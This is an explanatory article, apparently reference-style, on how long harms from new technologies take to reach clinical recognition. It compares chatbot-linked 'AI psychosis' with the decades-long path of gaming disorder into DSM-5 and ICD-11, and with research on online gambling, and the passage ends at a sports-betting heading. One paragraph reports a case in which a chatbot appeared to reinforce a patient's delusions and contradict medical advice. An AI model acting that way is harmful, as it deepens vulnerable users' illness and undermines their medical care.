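# How long harms from new technologies take to reach clinical recognition

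## What it means for a harm to be clinically recognised

Clinical recognition is the process by which doctors and health researchers come to agree that a harm exists, on how to identify it in a patient and on roughly how often it occurs. It can be slow for harms from new technologies. Commercial video games appeared in the early 1970s. In 1982, Ross, Finestone and Lavin published the first report of people whose gaming had damaged their lives (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, 2025). The official diagnosis, gaming disorder, took effect in 2022, forty years later.

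Harms from AI chatbots seem to have reached clinical recognition much faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2026, less than four years later, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States published an estimate of how common "AI psychosis" was among 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. AI psychosis is an informal name for delusions or other psychotic symptoms (signs that a person is losing touch with reality) that begin or worsen in connection with chatbot use. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that the clinicians found it rare overall.

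The forty-year and four-year figures measure different things. The forty-year period ends at a diagnosis, while the four-year period ends at a first estimate from one hospital, for a condition that the 2026 literature review *The Parallel Consultation* notes is not an established diagnosis. A fair comparison requires first deciding what counts as recognition and when the period starts.

### From anecdote to routine diagnosis

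Evidence about a new harm tends to build up in a rough order, usually starting with anecdotes. An anecdote is a single account of harm from a user, relative, journalist or clinician that has not been systematically checked. It gives researchers something to look for, but they cannot tell from it alone whether the account is accurate, whether the person was already ill or how many other people have had the same experience. Anecdotes also become more common as press interest grows, whether or not the harm is spreading.

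A case report is a clinician's published description of one patient. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard put such reports first among three lines of research on chatbots and delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. It reproduces parts of his conversations with a chatbot, which appeared to reinforce his delusions and to contradict medical advice. Such detail lets a reader see how the exchange might have fed the belief. But the diagnosis was a substance-induced episode, and a single case is not enough to separate the effect of the substance from that of the chatbot.

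A case series is a group of several case reports. If the patients have similar symptoms and used the technology in similar ways, coincidence becomes a weaker explanation, and clinicians can begin to define the harm. But a series has no comparison group. Aarhus University's *New research* describes 38 psychiatric patients in central Denmark whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse. Nobody could work out from those 38 cases alone what share of chatbot users come to harm, or whether similar patients who didn't use chatbots fared any better.

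The next step is usually a screening questionnaire, which turns the clinical description into a list of questions with a cut-off score. Researchers can then screen thousands of people without interviewing each one. A high score is not a diagnosis, and when a condition is uncommon, most of the errors are false positives. For example, if 100 out of 10,000 players have a disorder, a questionnaire that detects 90% of them and correctly clears 95% of everybody else will flag 90 real cases and 495 players who are well. Only 90 of the 585 flagged players, about 15%, have the disorder. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. A survey that counted every high score as a case would report that nearly 6% of players were ill, when the true figure was 1%.

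A survey of a representative sample can establish roughly how common a set of symptoms is at one moment, provided the questionnaire is sound and researchers agree on the cut-off. Researchers did not agree on a cut-off for gaming, and *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* (Humphreys, 2019) reports a literature review in which prevalence ranged from 0.7% to 27.5%. A single survey also cannot show causation. If heavy players are more often depressed, gaming may have lowered their mood, or low mood may have led them to play. A hospital-based estimate like Vanderbilt's counts cases among people already in care, so it is a poor guide to the risk among users in general.

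Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, help show whether the technology use or the illness came first. They also show whether a condition lasts. Musetti and colleagues cite a study by Hong and colleagues in which 60.4% of participants with a gaming disorder diagnosis had a different diagnostic status a year later, perhaps because the sample included many mild cases. Even in these studies, a third factor, such as trouble at home, may explain both the heavy use and the illness. Experiments address this problem by randomly assigning people to use a technology or give it up, and they provide the strongest evidence about cause. But they are poorly suited to rare and severe harms. No ethics board would let researchers try to induce a psychosis, and if an outcome affects one person in 10,000 each year, a year-long trial with 1,000 participants would include an average of only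 0.1 cases.

At some point a professional body may publish a provisional diagnosis, with trial criteria that let different research teams study the same condition. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) did this for "internet gaming disorder" in 2013, in the fifth edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5). It listed the disorder as a "condition for further study". Using that label does not commit anyone to the view that the condition is a distinct illness.

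An official diagnosis, with its own entry in a current manual, commits the manual's publisher to the judgement that the evidence is sufficient. It also has practical consequences, because health insurers use diagnostic codes to decide what to pay for and governments use them to count cases. Other experts may still judge the evidence differently. Humphreys reports that critics thought the entry for gaming disorder was premature and feared overdiagnosis and stigma. Musetti and colleagues were still describing a debate over its validity in 2025.

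Routine use in clinics, the last stage, sometimes begins before a condition has formal criteria. A programme at the University Hospital of Geneva began treating internet-use disorders in 2007, and the Kurihama centre in Japan opened its own in 2011, both before any diagnostic manual contained even provisional criteria for gaming. Doctors could treat the patients who came to them, but according to Kurihama's head, Susumu Higuchi, they lacked a clear definition, which made it hard to monitor the problem or plan for it.

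### Who decides what enters the manuals

Two publications define official psychiatric diagnoses. The American Psychiatric Association (APA), a professional association, publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which covers all of medicine, and its member states adopt each revision by a vote of the World Health Assembly.

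For decades the American Psychiatric Association (APA) revised the DSM only as a whole, publishing full revisions in 1980, 1987, 1994 and 2013. A condition whose evidence became convincing in 1995 therefore had to wait eighteen years for the next full edition. The APA now concedes, in *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR*, that this approach kept new findings out of the manual as they emerged. The ICD changed even more slowly. WHO finished the tenth revision in 1992, and the World Health Assembly adopted the eleventh in 2019. WHO made smaller updates in between, but a review of the mental disorders as a whole had to wait for the new revision.

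Both bodies have since changed their methods. Since 2017, the APA has accepted proposals at any time, and anyone may submit one. A proposed new diagnosis needs data on its validity (whether the criteria pick out a real and distinct condition), its reliability (whether different clinicians reach the same answer about the same patient) and its usefulness in practice. A specialist review committee and a steering committee examine the proposal, and the public can comment on it, before the APA's Board and Assembly decide.

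Appelbaum, Leibenluft and Kendler (2021), in *Iterative Revision of the DSM*, reported on the first three years of this system, which they led. The committee received 29 proposals and sent 17 back for more data. One proposal led to a new diagnosis, prolonged grief disorder. Approval took more than two and a half years from submission, even though a version of the disorder was already in DSM-5 as a condition for further study and two major research groups had been working on it. This is only one case, but it suggests that the minimum delay now depends on review time rather than the wait for a new edition.

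The committee also declined to make suicidal behaviour a diagnosis, because it occurs across many disorders and sometimes without any, but gave it a code so that clinicians could record it. Appelbaum and colleagues were less sure how the system would handle a relatively rare syndrome, for which supporting data are hard to gather. This doubt matters for any technology that seriously harms a very small share of a very large number of users.

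In January 2026 the APA published a set of papers on the future of the DSM. WBHM (2026), a public radio station in Alabama, reported that the next DSM would be a "living document" online, with no strict timeline for its release.

WHO, too, lets any individual propose a change if they attach scientific evidence. Under its reference guide to ICD-11, whether a condition gets its own category depends on how often it appears in coded records of illness and death, what evidence the medical specialties can supply, and how useful the extra detail would be. WHO weighs these criteria against continuity with earlier revisions and the need to keep the list short. The frequency criterion is hard to apply to a new condition, because a condition without a code has no coded cases to count, but WHO can use other evidence. For gaming disorder, it ran a four-year consultation and, according to *The Clinical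 Consistency and Utility of ICD-11 Diagnostic Guidelines for Gaming Disorder*, drew on published literature, case series and clinicians' experience.

WHO updates ICD-11 every year, but makes changes that affect four- and five-character codes, including the one for gaming disorder, only every five years. A proposal that just misses one of those five-yearly updates waits almost five years for the next. According to a 2023 presentation to a US government advisory committee (NCVHS, 2023), there were no plans for an ICD-12, so new entries will probably follow this cycle for some time.

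Each country then has to adopt the new version, so a diagnosis can be in WHO's classification for years before doctors in some countries can record it. According to the World Economic Forum's *'Gaming disorder' has been classified as a mental health condition*, the United States did not switch to the tenth revision until 2015, twenty-three years after WHO finished it. Countries may keep using the old revision for as long as they need to, and WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* confirms that there is no penalty for switching late. By May 2026, 132 countries were at some stage of the move to ICD-11, according to WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026).

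### Where recognition can end

Most harms from technology have not needed a new diagnosis to be clinically recognised. Problems with gaming did lead to one, and people tend to think of that outcome when they ask how long recognition took.

Online gambling is the clearest example of recognition by linking an existing diagnosis to a new technology. Pathological gambling had been in the DSM since 1980. DSM-5 renamed it gambling disorder and grouped it with the substance addictions, which *Managing Problematic Usage of the Internet and Related Disorders* describes as the manual's first acknowledgement of behavioural addictions. The same criteria apply whether a person gambles on a phone or in a casino. The open questions were whether online betting produced more cases or more severe ones.

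The harm linked to pro-anorexia websites, which present extreme thinness as a goal and share ways to reach it, also falls under an existing diagnosis, since anorexia nervosa was in the diagnostic manuals long before the web. But the link between the technology and the disorder is harder to establish than it is for gambling, where the technology offers the same activity that defines the disorder. Someone can develop anorexia without seeing such a site, and people who are already ill may seek the sites out, so researchers have to show that visiting them causes or worsens the illness.

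For social media, the relevant end point is epidemiological consensus, meaning broad agreement among researchers on whether an exposure causes a harm and roughly how often. Neither manual has an entry for a social media disorder, and the main dispute concerns anxiety, depression and other common problems among teenagers, which have many causes. Researchers have not yet settled that dispute, but they could do so without creating a diagnosis.

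Clinicians could diagnose AI psychosis as one of the psychotic disorders already in the manuals, just as the existing gambling diagnosis covers new forms of gambling, or they may come to want a separate category. At the end of 2026, AI psychosis had no diagnosis of its own, and there was no agreed estimate of how common it was.

### Measuring the lag

Recognition lag is the time from a stated starting point to a stated end point, and the difficulty is in choosing those points. Public release is easy to date, but it counts years when a product may have had few users and so little chance of harming anyone. Mass use is closer to the moment when a harm could become common, but it requires a threshold for how many users count. The first known anecdote predates any medical evidence, but an earlier one may exist. The first case report has a firm date, but that date depends on when a clinician had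 the time and interest to write it.

Gaming shows how much this matters. The table takes 1972, when the first home console went on sale, as the date of release.

| Counting from | To provisional diagnosis (DSM-5, 2013) | To adoption of ICD-11 (2019) | To ICD-11 taking effect (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First home console, 1972 | 41 years | 47 years | 50 years |
| First case report, 1982 | 31 years | 37 years | 40 years |

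The lag for gaming disorder ranges from 31 to 50 years, even though the condition has unusually good records. If recognition requires a full diagnosis in the DSM, the lag cannot be measured yet, because the manual still lists gaming as a condition for further study. The lag for social media cannot be measured yet either, but it is at least as long as the time that has already passed.

A long lag is also poor evidence that a harm was real and that doctors were slow to see it. Recognition could take forty years because clinicians ignored good evidence, because the evidence stayed weak for most of that time, or because games in 2022 had little in common with games in 1982.

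## Video games: from a 1982 case report to a diagnosis in force in 2022

### Early reports and "internet addiction"

In 1982, Ross, Finestone and Lavin described their cases in a letter to the *Journal of the American Medical Association* titled "Space Invaders Obsession". The arcade game *Space Invaders* was then four years old. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* (Nagata, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) begins the history in 1983, when Soper and Miller wrote in a school counselling journal of "junk-time junkies" and an emerging addiction among students. Starting from 1983 shortens the recognition lag by only a year. Neither publication could show how common the problem was or whether the games had caused it.

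Researchers who tried to count cases in the 1990s had no criteria for gaming, so they adapted the DSM's criteria for pathological gambling. The British psychologist Mark Griffiths was among the first. In a study published in 1998, Griffiths and Nigel Hunt gave 387 adolescents a questionnaire based on these criteria and classified about one in five as "dependent" on computer games. That is hard to believe as a rate of illness. A gambler who plays for longer than intended usually loses money, but a twelve-year-old who does the same on a computer game may lose only some free time, so questions that identify ill gamblers can also include many keen, healthy players.

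Griffiths later proposed that all addictions share six components. The activity dominates the person's life (salience), changes their mood, and takes increasing time to have the same effect (tolerance). Stopping feels bad (withdrawal), the activity causes conflict, and attempts to give it up end in relapse. Many later questionnaires drew on this list. Young and Brand (2017), in *Merging Theoretical Models and Therapy Approaches*, point out that the list summarises symptoms without explaining the psychological processes behind them.

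Kimberly Young, an American psychologist and co-author of that article, had proposed a much broader condition, internet addiction, in 1995. She had collected 600 cases of people who said they had lost control of their internet use and whose studies, work, finances or relationships had suffered, but she had no comparison group. Many later studies relied on volunteers, who are more likely to have a problem than people chosen at random. A national survey in the United States in 2006 found that more than 10% of Americans met at least one criterion for problematic internet use, which is a very low threshold.

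The concept also grouped different activities together because they shared a medium, a weakness that better sampling could not fix. People use the internet to play, gamble, shop, watch pornography or talk to friends, and someone who gambles online all night may be addicted to gambling rather than to the internet. The psychiatrist Vladan Starcevic made this argument, and Young and Brand later accepted it and recommended naming the particular activity.

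Governments in East Asia began treating internet addiction long before researchers agreed on a diagnosis. Jerald Block, an American psychiatrist, reported in 2008 that South Korea had trained more than 1,000 counsellors to treat it and enlisted about 190 hospitals and treatment centres. By then China also had government clinics and military-style camps. Parents or officials forced many of the patients to attend, and some centres used electric shocks. In August 2009 a boy named Deng Senshan died at one of the camps, reportedly after a beating. Because there was no official diagnosis, each centre decided who was ill and how to treat them.

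A 2018 review by King and colleagues, summarised by Nagata and colleagues, found that East Asian prevention programmes formally recognised problematic gaming as a disorder, while those in the United States and Australia did not. The delay before recognition therefore depends on the country as well as on what counts as recognition. In South Korea, health services were treating the problem nationally at least six years before it appeared in DSM-5.

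### Why DSM-5 took up only gaming

Block wanted the APA to include internet addiction in its next manual. DSM-5, published in 2013, contained the much narrower "internet gaming disorder", which covered online games but not social media, pornography or any use of the internet for work or study. It also excluded online gambling, because gambling disorder already covered it.

The APA narrowed the condition to gaming to fit the evidence. *Diagnostic and Classification Considerations Regarding Gaming Disorder* (Vaccaro and Potenza, 2019) reports that much of this evidence came from studies of internet addiction among young men and boys in Asian countries, and that the APA warned in DSM-5 that it might not apply to other uses of the internet. Much of the internet use in these studies was gaming. Among South Korean middle-school boys, the group with the highest rate of internet addiction, online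 gaming accounted for 67% of recreational internet use.

The working group behind the entry thought the number of studies and the severity of the consequences justified taking gaming seriously. But findings from young Asian men did not show how the condition appeared in women, older adults or people in other countries, and the studies defined it in many different ways. The APA therefore made the diagnosis provisional and hoped further research would show whether the condition was clinically relevant and belonged in a later edition.

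The nine criteria are:

- preoccupation with internet games
- withdrawal symptoms when the person cannot play
- tolerance, meaning a need to spend more and more time playing
- failed attempts to control or stop playing
- loss of interest in earlier hobbies
- continued heavy play despite knowing about the problems it causes
- deceiving family members, therapists or others about the amount of play
- playing to escape or relieve a bad mood
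- risking or losing an important relationship, job or educational opportunity

A person has to meet at least five of the nine criteria within twelve months, and the gaming has to cause significant impairment or distress. There are 256 ways to meet five or more criteria, and two patients with five symptoms each may have only one in common. Critics objected that such a varied group might not all have the same disorder. Nagata and colleagues reply that many DSM diagnoses work this way, so the objection applies to much of the manual.

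A more specific complaint is that healthy players also meet some of the criteria. Players with and without a gaming disorder both reported playing to escape bad moods, as people also do with novels and television. Tolerance is also a doubtful criterion. A drinker with tolerance needs more alcohol to feel its effect, but Vaccaro and Potenza suggest that people may play for longer because they are pursuing complicated goals within a game or fear missing out on what other players are doing.

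### How gaming disorder entered ICD-11

WHO began holding yearly expert meetings on the subject in 2014, a year after DSM-5 appeared. According to Musetti and colleagues, 66 experts from 25 countries took part, under strict rules on conflicts of interest. The meetings built the case for including gaming disorder in the beta draft of ICD-11, a working version open to comment, and WHO added it in 2015. WHO released the finished text of ICD-11 in June 2018. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 25 May 2019, and it took effect on 1 January 2022.

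Adoption came about five years after the first expert meeting. Most of the time since 1982 had therefore passed before WHO started its formal process, and the wait for a new revision of the ICD explains only part of that time.

ICD-11 has three core criteria for gaming disorder. The person has impaired control over gaming, for example over when to start, how long to play and when to stop. Gaming takes increasing priority over other interests and daily activities. The person keeps playing, or plays more, despite negative consequences. Clinicians also have to rule out other explanations, such as a manic episode, and should not make the diagnosis only because somebody plays a lot.

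| | DSM-5 internet gaming disorder | ICD-11 gaming disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Condition for further study | Official diagnosis |
| Games covered | Mainly online games | Online and offline games |
| Core symptoms needed | Any five of nine | All three |
| Withdrawal and tolerance | Count towards the five | Not among the criteria |
| Deception and escape from bad moods | Count towards the five | Not among the criteria |
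| Harm to daily life | Significant impairment or distress | Significant impairment or distress, with more weight on impairment |
| Duration | 12 months | Normally 12 months, less in severe cases |

A student might think about games all day, get irritable without them, play for longer each month, play to forget a bad mood and lie to his parents about it. He would then have five of the nine DSM-5 symptoms. If he could still stop when he needed to, kept up with his friends and passed his exams, he would meet none of the ICD-11 criteria. He would not count as ill under DSM-5 either, because he would have no significant impairment, but a questionnaire that only adds up symptoms would flag him.

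In a comparison described by Musetti and colleagues, Yen, Chou, Liao and Ko found that the ICD-11 threshold was higher, mainly because it emphasizes impairment. This should mean that fewer healthy players are diagnosed, but it may also exclude people with real but milder problems. ICD-11 has a separate term for that group, hazardous gaming, which means a pattern of play that may harm the player or others but falls short of the disorder.

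The change of criteria also complicates the evidence. The questionnaire researchers have used most, the IGDS9-SF, has one question for each of the nine DSM-5 criteria. Much of the prevalence research has therefore measured the APA's provisional diagnosis, whose criteria are easier to meet than the official ones.

### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

Once gaming disorder was in the beta draft, researchers argued publicly over whether it should stay there. The Norwegian games researcher Espen Aarseth, Antonius van Rooij and colleagues published an open letter against the proposal in a journal in 2017. They argued that the research was of low quality, that the criteria leaned too heavily on those for gambling and drug use, and that researchers did not agree on the symptoms or how to measure them. They feared that doctors would treat healthy children for ordinary play and that the label would stigmatise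 millions of players. In a second paper, *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder*, published in 2018, van Rooij and colleagues urged WHO to err on the side of caution.

Hans-Jürgen Rumpf, Daniel King and colleagues replied in 2018 from a clinical and public health perspective. They argued that patients were already asking for help and that a diagnosis would make treatment easier to provide and study. In an interview with Humphreys, WHO's Vladimir Poznyak also pointed to rising demand for treatment. By 2019 Japan had 84 programmes for internet addiction, and gaming was the main problem for 241 of the 269 patients at the Kurihama centre. At the University Hospital of Geneva, it was the main problem for 43 of 110 patients. One Geneva patient, a 22-year-old man who had left school two years earlier, played for 18 hours a day and had developed blood clots in his legs from sitting still.

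These numbers show that some people who play games are in serious trouble, which few critics denied, but not that gaming is the illness. Demand for treatment also rises when more clinics open and when newspapers write about them.

Musetti and colleagues report that most psychiatrists and clinical psychologists supported the diagnosis, while its opponents came mainly from media psychology. This difference in profession probably explains some of the disagreement. Psychiatrists at addiction clinics see players with severe problems, whereas media psychologists usually survey players in general, most of whom are fine, and so worry more about how a diagnosis would affect ordinary players.

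The central scientific question was whether problematic gaming is a disorder in its own right or a result of other conditions. Ferguson and colleagues analysed data on 3,034 adolescents in Singapore and concluded that gaming problems made more sense as a consequence of other conditions, especially mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). On this view, a depressed teenager plays to feel better, and a doctor who treats the gaming may miss the depression. The conclusion depends on a statistical model of how the symptoms relate to one another, and other models may also fit the data. In a 2023 review, Ghali and colleagues found links between gaming disorder and depression in both directions.

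Nagata and colleagues add that many psychiatric conditions commonly occur alongside others, and that a way of coping can turn into a disorder. People with social anxiety who drink to get through parties may develop an alcohol problem that needs its own treatment. It is still unclear whether gaming often becomes a disorder in this way.

Supporters of the diagnosis also cited brain research. Scans of people with gaming disorder show some of the same patterns as scans of people with gambling or drug problems, for example in how they respond to pictures of the activity. Some of this evidence is thin. Vaccaro and Potenza discuss three studies of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, that each included only five people with internet addiction. Better studies compare people with the disorder to people who play for about as many hours without harm, so that playing time cannot explain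 any difference. Several of these studies found differences in brain regions involved in self-control and reward. But the differences could have existed before the person started playing, and Vaccaro and Potenza say more research is needed to find out.

The games industry also opposed the diagnosis. In 2019 the Entertainment Software Association, which represents American publishers, stated that "common sense and objective research prove video games are not addictive". Its members had a financial interest in that conclusion. The academic critics' arguments about measurement and cause do not depend on the industry's position, and evidence since 2018 has supported some of them.

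Critics also argued that support for the diagnosis owed much to moral panic, an exaggerated public fear of the kind that has greeted many new media. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Moral panic and gaming disorder*, using a survey of 2,000 South Koreans. People with a more negative view of young people, or a stronger sense of duty to protect them from the media, also tended to dislike games, and those who disliked games were more likely to want gaming problems classed as a disease. Ferguson, a long-standing critic of the diagnosis, co-wrote the paper. The result helps to explain public opinion, but it has no bearing on whether the disorder exists, since people can support a sound diagnosis for poor reasons.

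### How common it is, and how long it lasts

In 2017 Andrew Przybylski, Netta Weinstein and Kou Murayama published one of the largest early tests of the DSM-5 criteria, using four international surveys with 18,932 participants in total. More than two-thirds of the players reported no symptoms, and between 0.3% and 1.0% of the general population might have qualified for a diagnosis. Evidence linking the disorder to poor health was mixed. Critics of the diagnosis widely cited the study because its estimates were so low, although even 0.3% of a large country's population is many people.

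Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have mostly produced higher figures. Nagata and colleagues bring several of them together:

| Meta-analysis | Studies pooled | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Stevens and colleagues, 2021 | 53 studies, worldwide | 3.05%, or 1.96% with stricter sampling |
| Limone and colleagues, 2023 | 12 studies | 5.0% |
| Satapathy and colleagues, 2024 | 84 studies | 8.6% |
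| Gou and colleagues, 2024 | 43 studies of Chinese adolescents | 10% |
| Gisbert-Pérez and colleagues, 2026 | 93 studies of young adults | 6.1% |

They conclude that 6–10% of adolescents and young adults worldwide have one of the two disorders, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate. These estimates differ from Przybylski's partly because teenagers tend to have higher rates than the population as a whole. Sampling also affects the estimates. When Stevens and colleagues kept only the studies with stricter sampling, their estimate fell by about a third, but the margin of error then ran from 0.19% to 17.12%, too wide to show whether the problem is rare or common.

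Pooling studies does not correct their weaknesses. Gisbert-Pérez and colleagues combined studies covering 149,601 people, with prevalence estimates ranging from 0% to 63%. They rated about 40% of the samples as low in quality and only 9% as high. Estimates were higher in samples made up entirely of gamers and lower in larger samples. The choice of cut-off can matter more than any of these factors. Vaccaro and Potenza cite estimates for adolescents from 0.3% in Germany to 50% in South Korea, depending on the threshold for a case.

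Prevalence can also stay stable while many individual diagnoses change. In the study by Hong and colleagues, 60.4% of the diagnosed participants had a changed diagnosis after a year, but the overall rate of gaming disorder stayed about the same because new cases roughly replaced the old ones. The least stable criterion was loss of interest in other activities, which changed in 60.7% of cases, followed by loss of control at 55.7%.

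In an earlier international survey by Castro-Calvo and colleagues, experts agreed that every part of the ICD-11 definition except loss of interest separated problematic gaming from healthy gaming. Loss of control is a more awkward case because Adamkovic and colleagues, who studied 2,846 young adult players and 746 esports players, found it to be one of the two symptoms most closely tied to the others. If such a central symptom comes and goes within a year, a single assessment is an unreliable basis for a diagnosis.

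Many people who seek treatment, however, still have difficulties one to five years later, according to Vaccaro and Potenza. Both findings could be true if the diagnosis covers a small group with a persistent illness and a larger group with temporary problems. The many mild cases in Hong and colleagues' sample fit this explanation. For the larger group, the critics' fear of unnecessary treatment seems reasonable.

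### The position in 2026

For thirteen years, DSM-5 has listed internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study. In 2019 Charles O'Brien, who had chaired the APA committee responsible for the entry, told Humphreys that the classification was under review and that the APA could change it. In September 2026 Nagata and colleagues still described the disorder as not fully adopted.

An international team used almost 250 reviews and meta-analyses to compare gambling disorder with several other conditions across 75 factors. Xinhua's *Gaming, binge eating share traits with recognized addictions* (2026) reports that gaming disorder was 98.9% similar to gambling disorder. Some of that similarity may come from the definitions, since people selected with nearly the same criteria are likely to resemble one another. Researchers built the early gaming questionnaires from gambling criteria, and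 Floros and Mylona, whose review Musetti and colleagues discuss, found the ICD-11 criteria for the two disorders essentially identical.

Young's broader idea also still has support. *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (The Irish Times, November 2026) reported on researchers who want health authorities to address a range of compulsive online behaviours, including pornography use, shopping and "cyberchondria", the compulsive searching for health information. Neither manual includes a general diagnosis of internet addiction, more than thirty years after Young proposed one.

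South Korea, which was treating internet addiction on a large scale by 2007, has still not adopted WHO's code for gaming disorder. Its national classification of diseases follows the ICD, but the government has to approve each revision. After the 2019 vote, it set up a body of officials, doctors and industry representatives to decide what to do. The health ministry and psychiatrists wanted the code. The culture ministry and the games industry thought the medical evidence was too weak and feared the code would hurt exports. The Asia Business Daily's *Is Gaming Disorder a Disease?* reports that the body broke up after about six years without agreeing, and passed on its members' individual opinions.

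Politicians have mostly sided with the industry. In 2024 a member of parliament, Kang Yu-jung, proposed a bill to keep gaming disorder out of the national classification, according to The Korea Times' *Should Korea classify game addiction as a disease?* (2024). In October 2025 President Lee Jae-myung said that games are not addictive substances, and industry groups welcomed his statement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Game Industry Associations Welcome President Lee's Statement*. In 2022 South Korea had also repealed its ban on late-night gaming by younger teenagers. A paper by Lee and colleagues cites evidence that the ban had not helped the teenagers' sleep or mental health.

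The trade publication KoreaGameDesk expected South Korea to adopt the code by mid-2026, but the question was still open that October. In ETNews' *어떤 증거가 나오면 의견을 바꾸겠는가* ("What evidence would change your mind?", 2026), the psychologist Lee Jang-ju complained that each side presented only the evidence that suited it. He proposed that both sides agree in advance on what would settle the matter. His tests include whether the disorder is distinct from depression, anxiety and family conflict, whether different questionnaires give the same result for the same person, whether gaming causes the difficulties, whether they last, and whether a separate code helps people recover better than existing support does.

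## Online gambling: an old diagnosis and a new route to it

The APA added pathological gambling to the DSM in 1980, about fifteen years before the first online casinos opened. It acted largely on the advice of Robert Custer, a psychiatrist who had treated gamblers at a veterans' hospital in Ohio. Because the diagnosis already existed, researchers did not have to prove that people can lose control of their gambling, as they had to for video games. They only had to find out whether the internet made the problem worse, and they still disagree about part of the answer.

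### From the first online casinos to the first surveys

The 1980 manual classed pathological gambling, like kleptomania and fire-setting, as a failure to resist an impulse. In 2013 the APA moved it to the addictions because gambling problems and addictions to alcohol or drugs have similar symptoms, involve similar brain responses to rewards, and often occur together. It also dropped a criterion about committing crimes to pay for gambling and lowered the threshold for diagnosis from five of ten symptoms to four of nine. The nine include betting ever larger sums, lying about gambling and relying on other people for money. They also include going back another day to win back losses, which fits a casino better than a phone because a gambler can try again on a phone within seconds.

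WHO's ICD-11 allows clinicians to record gambling disorder as predominantly online or predominantly offline. This option came more than twenty years after the first online casinos opened.

The first warning came much sooner, in 1996, when Mark Griffiths published a short note on internet gambling. He expected trouble because people would be able to gamble at home, alone and at any hour. Hardly anyone had gambled online yet, so he reasoned from research on slot machines and other fast games. In a British survey he published in 2001, 495 of 2,098 people used the internet, and about 1% of those users had ever gambled on it. That was around five people, far too few to reveal a harm.

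In 2002 George Ladd and Nancy Petry published the first alarming figures on online gambling, from 389 patients at medical and dental clinics in the United States. About 8% had gambled online. Roughly three-quarters of them had some gambling problems, compared with about a fifth of the other patients. But only about 30 patients had gambled online, and patients at a few clinics may not resemble gamblers in general.

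Britain had better data, from national surveys in 1999, 2007 and 2010. Researchers using the DSM criteria of the time classed 0.6% of adults as problem gamblers in 1999 and 2007, and 0.9% in 2010. The 2010 survey had 7,756 respondents, so the apparent rise amounts to about 23 extra people in the sample. Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues point out in *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes* (2021) that such estimates depend on fewer than 100 cases, and that people with a gambling problem may hide it or misremember what they spent.

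In the 2007 survey, Griffiths, Heather Wardle and colleagues found a gambling problem in 5% of people who had gambled online in the past year and in 0.5% of other gamblers. This was strong national evidence of an association, about twelve years after the first online casinos, but it did not show which caused the other. People with a serious problem tend to use whatever forms of gambling are available, including websites. Debi LaPlante and colleagues reanalysed the survey in 2011. After they adjusted for how many kinds of gambling each person did, most of the links between particular kinds and the disorder weakened or disappeared.

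### What betting accounts and bank records added

LaPlante also belonged to a Harvard-affiliated team, with Richard LaBrie and Howard Shaffer, that studied online gamblers' betting records rather than their recollections. The European betting site bwin supplied the records and helped fund the research. In 2007 the team reported on 40,499 people who had opened accounts in February 2005 and bet on sports over the next eight months. The typical customer placed two or three bets of about €4 every fourth day. About 1% of customers bet far more than the rest.

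The team kept following these customers. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* describes a sample that had grown to 47,000 sports bettors in 84 countries, 92% of them men, with an average age of 30. In 2008 LaPlante and colleagues reported that most new customers soon cut back, but that some of the heaviest live bettors did not. Live betting means betting on events during a match, such as which side will take the next corner kick, so the customer learns the result quickly and can bet again. *The Relationship Between In-Play Betting and Gambling Problems in an Australian Context* reports that live bettors who bet often and intensely in their first month, with stakes that varied widely, were more likely to report a gambling problem when they closed their accounts.

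These records looked more reassuring than the surveys, partly because they recorded bets, while the surveys asked about symptoms. *bwin* did not know its customers' incomes, so it could not tell whether a loss of €50 a week was trivial or ruinous. It also had data only from its own site, so someone who lost heavily across five sites could look like a moderate bettor on each. Customers who opened an account and soon lost interest lowered the typical figure further. The surveys covered all of a person's gambling but depended on memory and honesty. The two results are also closer than they seem, since 95% of the online gamblers in the 2007 survey did not have a gambling problem either.

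Some researchers have tried to identify the disorder from account data alone. *Applying the DSM-5 Criteria for Gambling Disorder to Online Gambling* searched the accounts of 982 British customers of the betting company Unibet for behaviour that might correspond to the diagnostic symptoms. Account data may show some symptoms, such as chasing losses, but not others, such as lying to a spouse. Kahlil Philander had earlier tried machine learning and concluded that betting patterns were not enough to classify probable disordered gamblers with reasonable accuracy, as quoted by Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur (2024) in *Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling*.

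Bank records solve two of these problems because they cover payments to every site and include income. Muggleton and colleagues used anonymous records from Lloyds Banking Group, Britain's largest retail bank. In a random sample of 102,195 customers, 43% made at least one electronic gambling payment in 2018. Half of the gamblers spent £125 or less that year, but the average was £1,345 because a few people spent far more. The top tenth spent more than £1,800 each, close to 8% of their total spending.

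Heavier gamblers had more financial trouble. When the share of spending that went on gambling rose by 10 percentage points, the proportion of people with a payday loan rose from 0.97% to 1.47%, and the chance of a missed mortgage payment nearly doubled. The researchers also followed 6.5 million customers from 2013 to 2019. Among 44-year-old women, about 50 in 10,000 non-gamblers died within five years, compared with 69 in 10,000 of those who gambled away 30% of their money.

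None of this establishes cause, because a lost job or depression could lead to both heavy gambling and debt. The bank's gambling category also combined websites with betting shops, casinos and lotteries, so the study cannot show how much of the harm came from online gambling. It does show that heavy gambling can develop within six months. Of 2,168 people gambling heavily in the spring of 2015, about half had already been doing so three years earlier, but about 7% had not been gambling at all six months before.

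### American sports betting after 2018

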